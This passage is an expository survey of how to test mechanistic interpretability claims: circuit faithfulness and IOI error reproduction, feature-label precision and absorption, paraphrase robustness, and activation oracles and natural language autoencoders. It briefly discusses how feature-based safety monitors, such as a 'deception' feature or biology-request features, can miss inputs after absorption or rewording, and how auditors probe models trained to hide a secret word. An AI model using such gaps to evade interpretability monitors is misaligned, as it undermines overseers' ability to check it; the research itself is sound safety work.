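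The draws must also be independent, but the million mixed pairs are not because each sentence appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 draws, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a one-point margin. Their matched run used a million independent pairs, so the result applies to it without this adjustment.

Bounding the worst-case disagreement between a circuit and its model requires a proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to the pixels of an image. In tests on small image classifiers, a standard method that checked circuits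 only on sampled inputs produced circuits of which between 9.5% and 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. A search that kept only circuits proven to stay within it reached 100%, with circuits only slightly larger. But on one dataset this search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second, and verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

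### The model's own mistakes as test inputs

Some of the most informative inputs are the ones the model gets wrong, and these require no search. If the model outputs "Courtney" where "Sara" is correct, a circuit that outputs "Sara" does the task better than the model but leaves out whatever caused the model's error.

GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on IOI that ordinary scores barely reflect whether a circuit reproduces them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts and found that the model preferred the wrong name on 884. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of its errors. They therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong, counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer.

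With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, where 1 means that its average logit gap equals the model's. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. Those circuits were meant to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, so their low rates can't be explained simply by a focus on correct answers.

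Resampling ablation raised the manual circuit's error reproduction to 40.6%, but faithfulness fell to 0.644 and agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. The improvement is smaller than it seems because, with only two names to choose from, a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

#### Close calls and missing parts

Close calls explain very little of the gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors. They could matter because when the model only just prefers the wrong name, a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching errors with correct answers that the model had given by a similar margin, to within 0.1 logits, which they could do for 805 of the 884 errors. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the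 matched errors.

The objection is stronger for a circuit in a Llama model tested on multiple-choice science questions. The circuit matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors. Without this control, the circuit would have seemed to have the same fault as the IOI circuit.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. They used gradients to estimate which omitted attention heads, at which positions, would help reproduce the model's errors. They measured the exact effects of the most promising candidates and kept those that helped without greatly reducing agreement on correct answers. The search ended with 63 additions, each one head at one position. On 26,000 held-out prompts, which included 225 errors, error reproduction rose from 14.2% to 75.1% (137 more errors),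 while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points (106 fewer answers).

Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors (median 29.3%), so adding almost anything helps a little, but the chosen heads helped much more.

Some of the missing heads carry information about the object. For the 137 newly matched errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information from these heads with the information for "snack" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects which name the model suppresses, although the three-step algorithm doesn't include the object. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit does worst with particular objects, but the experiment can't show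 whether romance or some other property of the object has the effect.

#### Reproducing errors for the wrong reason

A circuit can also match the model's errors without containing their cause. For example, adding a constant to the score of the repeated name turns some right answers into wrong ones, regardless of why the model makes its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the circuits by ablating with activations from prompts on which the model errs. The circuits then reproduced more of the model's errors, but adding a constant reproduced at least as many while losing about as many correct answers. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that those activations captured the cause of the errors.

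The 63 additions passed the same control. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the shift to match the larger circuit's agreement on correct answers, the shift reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, while the larger circuit reproduced 75.1%. But for a Qwen model answering science questions, they improved both measures without changing the circuit by fitting a separate constant for each answer letter. Error reproduction rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers rose from 59.3% to 70.3%.

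Zhang and colleagues conclude that reproducing errors is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only if the explanation is meant to cover the model's choices in general. Someone who claims only that the circuit explains how the model succeeds can accept the 15.2%, but then can't use the circuit to diagnose failures. The test also needs a model that makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because the model's top answer there is always valid, so the good results for that circuit don't include this test.

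### Automating the search

Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. If a tester can express failure as a number, a program can search for inputs that increase that number.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched with gradients, adapting an existing method for writing jailbreaks. The method computes how a small change to each token's embedding would affect the target and uses this to shortlist replacement tokens. Replacing a token is not a small change, so the gradient only roughly predicts its effect. The method therefore runs the model on each shortlisted input, scores it exactly and keeps the best. Changing a single token was often enough to alter which sparse autoencoder features were active, with little effect on the language model's own activations.

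Their targets were features, but the KL divergence between a circuit and its model also has a gradient, so the same kind of search could look for inputs where the circuit fails to match the model. A tester would have to restrict the replacements. For IOI, the search could change the names, places and objects but not the rest of the template. Otherwise it would probably return strange strings of text, which wouldn't test a claim about ordinary sentences.

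A language model can also write the inputs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activates a feature supposedly specific to reasoning. Gemini proposed other patterns the feature might respond to, such as the phrase "Let's break down". It then wrote text that contains the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that keep the reasoning but drop the pattern. Ma and colleagues ran each text through the model under study. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level it reached on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once they had three counterexamples of each kind.

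The search found counterexamples of both kinds for all 248 features examined. Running the model shows whether a feature was active, but deciding whether a text contains reasoning, or whether a paraphrase preserves it, requires judgment. Because the search succeeded every time, it is also unclear whether any feature could pass. Running the search on a feature whose meaning is already known would help answer that.

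In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. Their agent observes a component, proposes its role, writes down which result would refute the proposal, and runs an intervention. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent revises it and tries again. They tested the agent with four language models on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The model that was best at classifying components assigned 79% of them to the correct one of five broad roles, and another model described 83% of the tasks correctly.

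The agents' first guesses were usually reasonable. More of the failures came from the tests, because the agents planned incomplete experiments, wrote code that crashed or left hypotheses unresolved. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded. If an agent reports no counterexample, its test may simply not have worked, so a tester should read the code and the raw results before counting the report as a pass.

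Famous circuits are poor tests of such agents. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark because a language model may have memorized the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also warns that apparent agreement between agents' and human experts' explanations can hide deeper problems with the evaluation.

### Confirming a find on fresh data

A single counterexample is easy to confirm by rerunning the same input with the same replacement. A few runs with other replacements will show whether the input or the replacement causes the disagreement. In the docstring case, these runs would distinguish a function that the circuit handles badly from the one replacement that makes the circuit fail on many functions.

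A pattern found by reading bad cases needs more evidence, because someone who reads enough of them will find something they have in common. The grouping by object used the same million pairs that had suggested the romantic pattern, so it supports the pattern less than a new sample would. A better check would be to write the pattern down, generate new pairs of sentences that differ only in the object, such as "kiss" and "snack", and use the same replacement for both. If the circuit does worse on the "kiss" sentences by about the same amount as before, the pattern is probably real. For the docstring circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso couldn't statistically confirm any pattern.

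Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, made this search systematic for interchange interventions. They test many pairs of inputs, swapping activations in both directions, and look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs behave as the explanation implies. They then train a classifier to predict whether an unseen input belongs to that group. If the classifier fails, the group's boundary may only reflect which inputs were sampled.

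In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C". One site seemed to encode the answer but passed only about 78% of interchange tests. The well-explained inputs were mostly those where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. Classifiers could predict which new inputs would be well explained, which suggested that the explanation needed a separate variable for "A and B". The procedure discards every input that the model answers incorrectly, to separate bad explanations from bad performance. It therefore can't find the kind of failure that Zhang and colleagues studied, so a thorough tester would use both methods.

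A targeted search also can't directly show how common failures are, because it seeks them out. Asiaee solves this by mixing the search with ordinary sampling and reweighting the results. Suppose 1% of the inputs in the domain contain a troublesome object, and the circuit fails on all of these inputs and no others. A tester draws half of the inputs at random from the whole domain and half from the troublesome 1%, so about 50.5% of the draws fail. Each draw is then weighted by its probability in the domain divided by its probability in the mixture. Each failure gets a weight of about 0.02, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%. Because half of the draws always come from the whole domain, no weight can exceed 2, which keeps a few unusual draws from dominating the estimate.

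A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the score looks good will be overconfident, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Asiaee uses wider intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the tester can stop at any point.

The repaired IOI circuit shows why testing on a second fresh sample can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had set a limit of 0.5 percentage points on the loss of agreement with correct answers. The loss was 0.41 points on the 26,000 held-out prompts but 0.85 points on another 5,200 new prompts.

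## Testing what a neuron or feature is said to represent

The heads that Zhang and colleagues added to the IOI circuit carry some information about the object, but their experiment couldn't show whether the relevant property was romance or something else. Many explanations are less cautious and give a part a label, such as "this feature fires on words that start with S". (A neuron or feature fires when its activation is above some threshold, usually zero.)

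The label "words that start with S" is wrong if the feature does not activate on a word that starts with S, or if it activates on a word such as "cereal", which starts with the same sound but a different letter. If the label is also supposed to mean that the model uses the feature to track first letters, then changing the feature's activation should change the model's answers about first letters.

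### Precision and recall

A feature's precision is the share of the inputs activating it that have the property in its label. Its recall is the share of inputs with that property that activate it. Suppose a feature is labeled "words that start with S," and a tester runs 1,000 words through the model, 50 of which start with S. If 40 words activate the feature, and 36 of them start with S, its precision is 36/40, or 90%, and its recall is 36/50, or 72%.

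The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.80 here. A feature that fired on all 1,000 words would have perfect recall but only 5% precision, giving an F1 score of about 0.10.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare properties. The feature in the example is wrong about 18 words, so its accuracy is 98.2%, but a feature that never fired would score 95%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 metrics for scoring labels on two sizes of GPT-2. Accuracy ranked 13th on one and 14th on the other, while correlation ranked first on both.

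Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts can't reveal low recall, because the feature fires on all of them. To measure recall, a tester has to choose inputs that fit the label without looking at the activations. To measure precision, the tester has to collect inputs on which the feature fires weakly as well as strongly, and should deliberately add near-misses, because a random sample may contain very few.

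### A BERT neuron with several meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meanings of songs. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In online novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

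To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, and some random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions and 4 of 29 for random sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

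The random directions, which serve as a control, produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. The patterns differ between collections because each occupies its own region of the activation space.

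They also counted how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 27% of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels and 23% in the question-answering dataset. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both, compared with the 6% or so expected if the two collections were unrelated.

A label such as "Neuron 221 responds to questions about songs" may still be accurate if it is limited to Quora questions. A researcher who wants a more general label can check where the top examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that predict particular next words, and found that each set of top examples came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active on only one type of text.

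### GPT-4's confident labels

In 2023 researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label, then calculating how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels that scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached.

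For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. A large collection of text was also searched for passages on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fit the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (recall), and only 50% of the passages on which they fired fit the label (precision). The paper swaps these two terms because it treats the label as a predictor of the neuron, rather than the neuron as a detector of the property. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled "color-related words", fired on "violet"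 and "pink" but not on "magenta".

A wrong label can still get a high score from GPT-4 because each score used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance of this. Huang and colleagues instead tested phrases generated from the label, and we would expect about half of those to contain "2001".

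Their test may somewhat understate the labels' precision, because it counted any activation above zero as firing. The original scores were meant to show that a label covers a neuron's *strongest* activations, so some of the false positives may be weak activations that the label wasn't meant to explain. The low threshold doesn't explain why some neurons failed to fire on phrases that fit their labels.

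#### Swapping the neurons' values

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. For a neuron labeled "years", one can run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001.

The experiments used tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and swapped increasingly large groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant words in the test sentences had far more effect, although this method had the advantage of using those sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons.

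They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. This is only weak evidence against any one label, since the model may spread a concept over many neurons. The result for groups of neurons is stronger evidence that the labels are a poor guide to which neurons matter.

Researchers have to decide what a label covers before running any of these tests. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. The written plan should therefore list phrases that should and should not make the neuron fire.

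### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders systematically tend to produce features that don't activate on some of the inputs they seem to represent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, for which the correct labels are indisputable. They used Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and published autoencoders for it.

Feature 6510 in layer 3 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a simple classifier can identify the word's first letter from the activations. Feature 1085 activates on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants.

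Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short", to see which feature supplied that letter. Feature 1085, the "short" feature, had by far the largest effect. They then removed the part of it that points in the "starts with S" direction, and ablating what was left had no significant effect. Feature 1085 had therefore absorbed the information that the general "starts with S" feature seemed to represent.

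This happens because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the model's activations with as few active features as possible. Since "short" always starts with S, separate features for the word and its first letter would both have to be active. The autoencoder can use one fewer feature by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the general "starts with S" feature off for that word.

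A small simulation with four artificial features produced the same effect. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned a version of the more general feature that switched off whenever the more specific one was active. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

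They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general features don't activate at all and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also doesn't work in Gemma's later layers, where attention has already moved information about the first letter to another position. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a newer type of autoencoder, still uses this first-letter test.

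Low recall can also occur without absorption, when two features split the words between them. In another autoencoder, one feature fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Each missed many words, but together they covered the letter well. A tester can distinguish this from absorption by checking whether a classifier using two features has a much higher F1 score than one using only the best feature.

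Absorption also limits what we can conclude when a feature doesn't fire. Feature 6510's failure to fire on "short" refutes the claim that it fires on every word that starts with S, but not the claim that the model represents first letters. The same problem could make a monitor unreliable, because a feature labeled "deception" may not fire on a kind of deception that a more specific feature has absorbed.

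### Supposed reasoning features

A label such as "reasoning" is harder to test than a label for a first letter, because text that contains reasoning also tends to contain particular words. Before their Gemini search, which found counterexamples for all 248 features it examined, Ma and colleagues tested a larger group of features in a simpler way. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, a common way to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text, which contained no reasoning.

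This was enough to raise the activations of between 45% and 90% of the features. The lowest threshold for counting a feature was a small increase, 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature was judged by its strongest result across several ways of inserting words, which raised the totals. Even so, between 23% and 66% of features in the 14 main combinations rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

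The search with Gemini covered only the features that the inserted words did not affect. Many of them responded to phrases that introduce a plan or an academic explanation, such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favor such cues. Suppose every reasoning text produces the same activation in one direction, because of a common word like "wait", while the reasoning itself varies between texts and spreads over many other directions. The penalty that keeps features sparse sets small values to zero. If the varying part has a total size of 1 spread over four directions, a typical value in each is 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.3 would leave more than half of the values. If it spreads over 100 directions, a typical value is 0.1, and the same cutoff would remove about 99.7% of them. The common word's activation remains in both cases. This simplified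 model shows how the problem could arise, but not that it explains these features.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the top features in one model. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, whereas strengthening a feature that carries out reasoning might be expected to improve the model's answers. They don't consider this a reliable test, since changing a model's wording can affect its scores without changing how it reasons. Strengthening a genuine feature too much could also damage the model.

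These results count against labeling any of the tested features "reasoning". They don't show that the models lack internal reasoning, which could depend on many features at once.

### Features that change with a synonym

If features represent meaning, most active features should stay active when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on Wikipedia sentences in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They chose a word in each sentence and compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after changing the preceding words. Besides sparse autoencoders, they tested transcoders, which use a few active features to imitate an MLP's output.

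They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.27 means that about eight or nine of the 20 features stay the same. This table gives the results for the worst layer in four of the nine networks they tested:

| Network | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Earlier text rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
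| GPT-2 sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 1.5B sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

With one synonym, the other five networks fell between 0.46 and 0.56.

To get these figures, however, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence and noted the lowest and highest value of each number. A program then searched everything between those limits for the activation that changed the top 20 features most. If two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the search also covers (1, 0), which neither produces. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, so the search covers a vast number of such combinations, many of which may not correspond to any real sentence. The overlap of 0.27 is therefore closer to a worst case than to the usual effect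 of a synonym.

The same caution applies to the paper's main example, a request for help to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. One permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". Within the limits, the search found an activation for which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, so a monitor that relied on them would miss the request. However, the actual sentence with "somebody" might not have this effect.

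#### What they could prove

A search can show that the overlap may fall this far, but it can't rule out a larger fall. Ladner and Althoff found a level below which the overlap cannot fall by calculating the lowest and highest values that each feature could take anywhere within the limits. A feature from the original top 20 must stay there if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest value. For instance, if a feature never drops below 3 and only 12 others can reach 3, it always stays in the top 20. If *s* features pass this test, the overlap is at least *s*/(40 − *s*).

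For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the proof could guarantee the survival of only 2–3 of the 20 features, so the overlap is at least about 0.05 to 0.08. Retraining the autoencoder to withstand such changes reduced the proven limit on its reconstruction error by about 90% but barely increased the number of guaranteed features. The other 17 or 18 features may still survive in practice, because the proof assumes that all competing features can reach their highest values at the same time, which may be impossible.

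Some features should also be expected to change, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym. An accurate description of the model's internals should often differ in those cases. The synonyms came from a dictionary-like database and could change the meaning in context, and Ladner and Althoff chose target words with many senses. Stability alone also doesn't show that features are accurate, because an autoencoder whose features never changed would have perfect overlap without describing anything about the model.

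The 21% figure comes from real paraphrases, while the overlaps come from the search, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much of the change is an error. A more informative test would use only real paraphrases that barely change the model's output and count how many features change.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Some newer tools describe a whole activation in ordinary language instead of labeling features one by one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt and asked questions like "Is this a positive sentiment?" One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the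 best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another test, involving hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at the AI company Anthropic. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. The reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original activation and does not directly require the text to be true.

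Both kinds of tool produce made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but the specifics wrong. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighboring words are more likely to be true.

#### Detecting invented content

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split each description of an activation into separate claims and compare each claim with the text that produced the activation. The model marked each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote the text when it marked a claim as supported or contradicted. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or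 contradicted.

According to one source text, "Jonn Hart" is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave several real names for Hart, all wrong.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If the model is planning to write "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit may be correct even though the word isn't in the text yet. So the figures measure how well the descriptions match the text, and they may overstate the number of errors about the model. Claims that the text contradicts, such as the invented names, are harder to defend.

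The descriptions were still useful overall. Another language model, given only the description, correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected it to reduce invention, because removing true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the rate of invention did not fall. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, invention increased as reconstruction improved. Training can reward a false detail if it helps the second model get closer to the right activation. Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, which kept much of the gain in usefulness with less growth in invention.

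#### Near-misses for whole descriptions

A good reconstruction can show that a description belongs to a particular activation without showing that the description's claims are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The true description gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When it was compared with a fluent description of the same activation that had one claim made false, the result was close to chance. Against versions with one, two or four false claims, the true description gave the better reconstruction 56% to 64% of the time.

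Lek and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a near-miss test. They compared descriptions of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model who lent the book. After a few hundred training steps, the correct answer was roughly three to eleven times as probable with the right description as with the near-miss. Because the test involves two different activations, it measures whether descriptions carry details beyond the topic, but not whether someone can spot a false claim within one description, as a safety auditor needs to.

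Interventions can test a description of an activation without relying on its wording alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one using a rhyme about a man grabbing a carrot. The description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

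#### Vague answers and silent oracles

An activation oracle can avoid false details by giving vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* classified 49.4% of an oracle's answers as generic. When asked what a model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any math problem. When pushed to be specific, the oracle confidently invented details.

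Making an oracle's answers less vague can make its errors easier to find without making the oracle worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raised the oracle's overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. An early change to the training data increased the measured rate of invented claims, which the paper attributes to the oracle making more specific claims. A tester should report the rates of both vagueness and invention, since an oracle that gives only generic answers will rarely say anything demonstrably false.

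An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that lost the ability to name a concept after fine-tuning that involved it. The original oracle could name the concept, and a linear classifier could find it inside the fine-tuned oracles, so the information was still there. The failing oracles were usually confident in their answers.

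An oracle's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the two were almost unrelated in some oracles. The paper describes sampling several answers instead and keeping only those that mostly agree. This can remove details that vary between samples, but not a mistake the oracle makes every time.

#### A baseline without activations

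Even when a tool that describes activations in words gives a correct answer, the answer may not come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model the original text but no activations, and the model did as well as these tools on some of the tasks researchers use to evaluate them. A high score on such a task is no evidence that a tool has read anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

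Withholding the text from an activation oracle doesn't fully prevent it from using the text. Much of its training consists of predicting words near an activation, so it can recover the nearby text and then answer as any reader would. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many apparent successes. As a capable language model, the oracle can also sometimes answer from its own knowledge. A fair baseline should therefore give a similar model the same question and the full text.

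The secret-word test is stronger in this respect, because the word appears nowhere in the text. But an auditor could also try prompting the model for the secret, for example by starting the user's message with "The secret is" and letting the model continue. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle matched or beat the best such method on only two of three secret-keeping tests, so on the third an auditor would have done better without looking at the activations.

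## Testing the explanation on a different distribution of inputs

The label "questions about songs" fits BERT's neuron 221 on Quora questions, but not on Wikipedia passages or novels. An explanation of a circuit can also fail when the inputs change. Searching for the worst cases within the original task won't reveal this, because it only tests the original kind of input.

### Choosing a shift

An explanation implies which changes to the input should make no difference and which should cause a failure. Here are six shifts that could test the IOI explanation:

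| Shift | Example | What a failure might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "handed a drink to" instead of "gave a drink to" | The heads depend on particular words |
| Template | A new sentence structure | The heads depend on where the names stand |
| Length | A sentence about the weather before John's second mention | The heads depend on the distance between names |
| Language | The same story in French | The heads depend on English grammar |
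| Topic | A courtroom instead of a shop | The place or object matters after all |
| Rare case | Mary's name also occurs twice | The model doesn't follow the three-step algorithm |

(Ladner and Althoff's synonym replacements were paraphrase shifts.)

A tester should change one property at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares how models copy common and rare words. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalized, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave each frequency range the same mix of lengths.

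The model also has to be able to do the task on the new inputs. In one variant of the copying task, the right answer was the word *before* a repeated sequence instead of the word after it. The model's accuracy was 0%, so there was no behavior to explain. The French version of IOI might have the same problem, because GPT-2 small learned mostly from English text.

### Three readings of a failure

Suppose an explanation stops matching the model on the new inputs. The model's behavior may have changed. The behavior may be the same but come from a different mechanism. Or the explanation may have been wrong from the start, and the original inputs hid the error. A tester can tell these apart by taking three measurements in order:

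1. Score the full model on the new inputs. If it no longer does the task, its behavior has changed. This counts against the explanation only if the explanation implies that the model should still succeed.
2. If the model still succeeds, search for a circuit on the new inputs and run the old and new circuits on both sets of inputs. If the parts found only in the new circuit help on the new inputs but not on the old ones, the mechanism has changed. The explanation may still be right for its original domain.
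3. If the same parts do the work on both sets, correct the explanation to fit the new inputs. Then go back to the original inputs and find an intervention for which the two versions predict different results. If the corrected version predicts the result and the original doesn't, the explanation was wrong from the start.

The results aren't always clear-cut, since a model can get worse at a task without failing completely. The tester also has to compare the circuit's output with both the full model's output and the right answer, because a circuit can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model.

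### IOI when both names repeat

Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small usually still prefers the right name when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such prompts too. One set of prompts inserts "Mary was happy" before John's second mention, and a longer set also adds "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind:

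| Prompts | Model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A gap of 2.12 means that the model assigns "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". The published algorithm drops both names, so a circuit that followed it should favor neither name. Instead, the circuit does better than the model. Anyone who checked only whether the circuit gave the right name would have concluded that the explanation generalizes very well.

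The circuit succeeds because the test removes the information that Mary also repeats. In the original sentences only John repeats, so the published circuit includes the connections that detect a repeat at the second "John" but not at any other name. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals on all other connections with averages, including those that detect the repeat of "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then suppressed "John", and the name movers output "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for John's second mention. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

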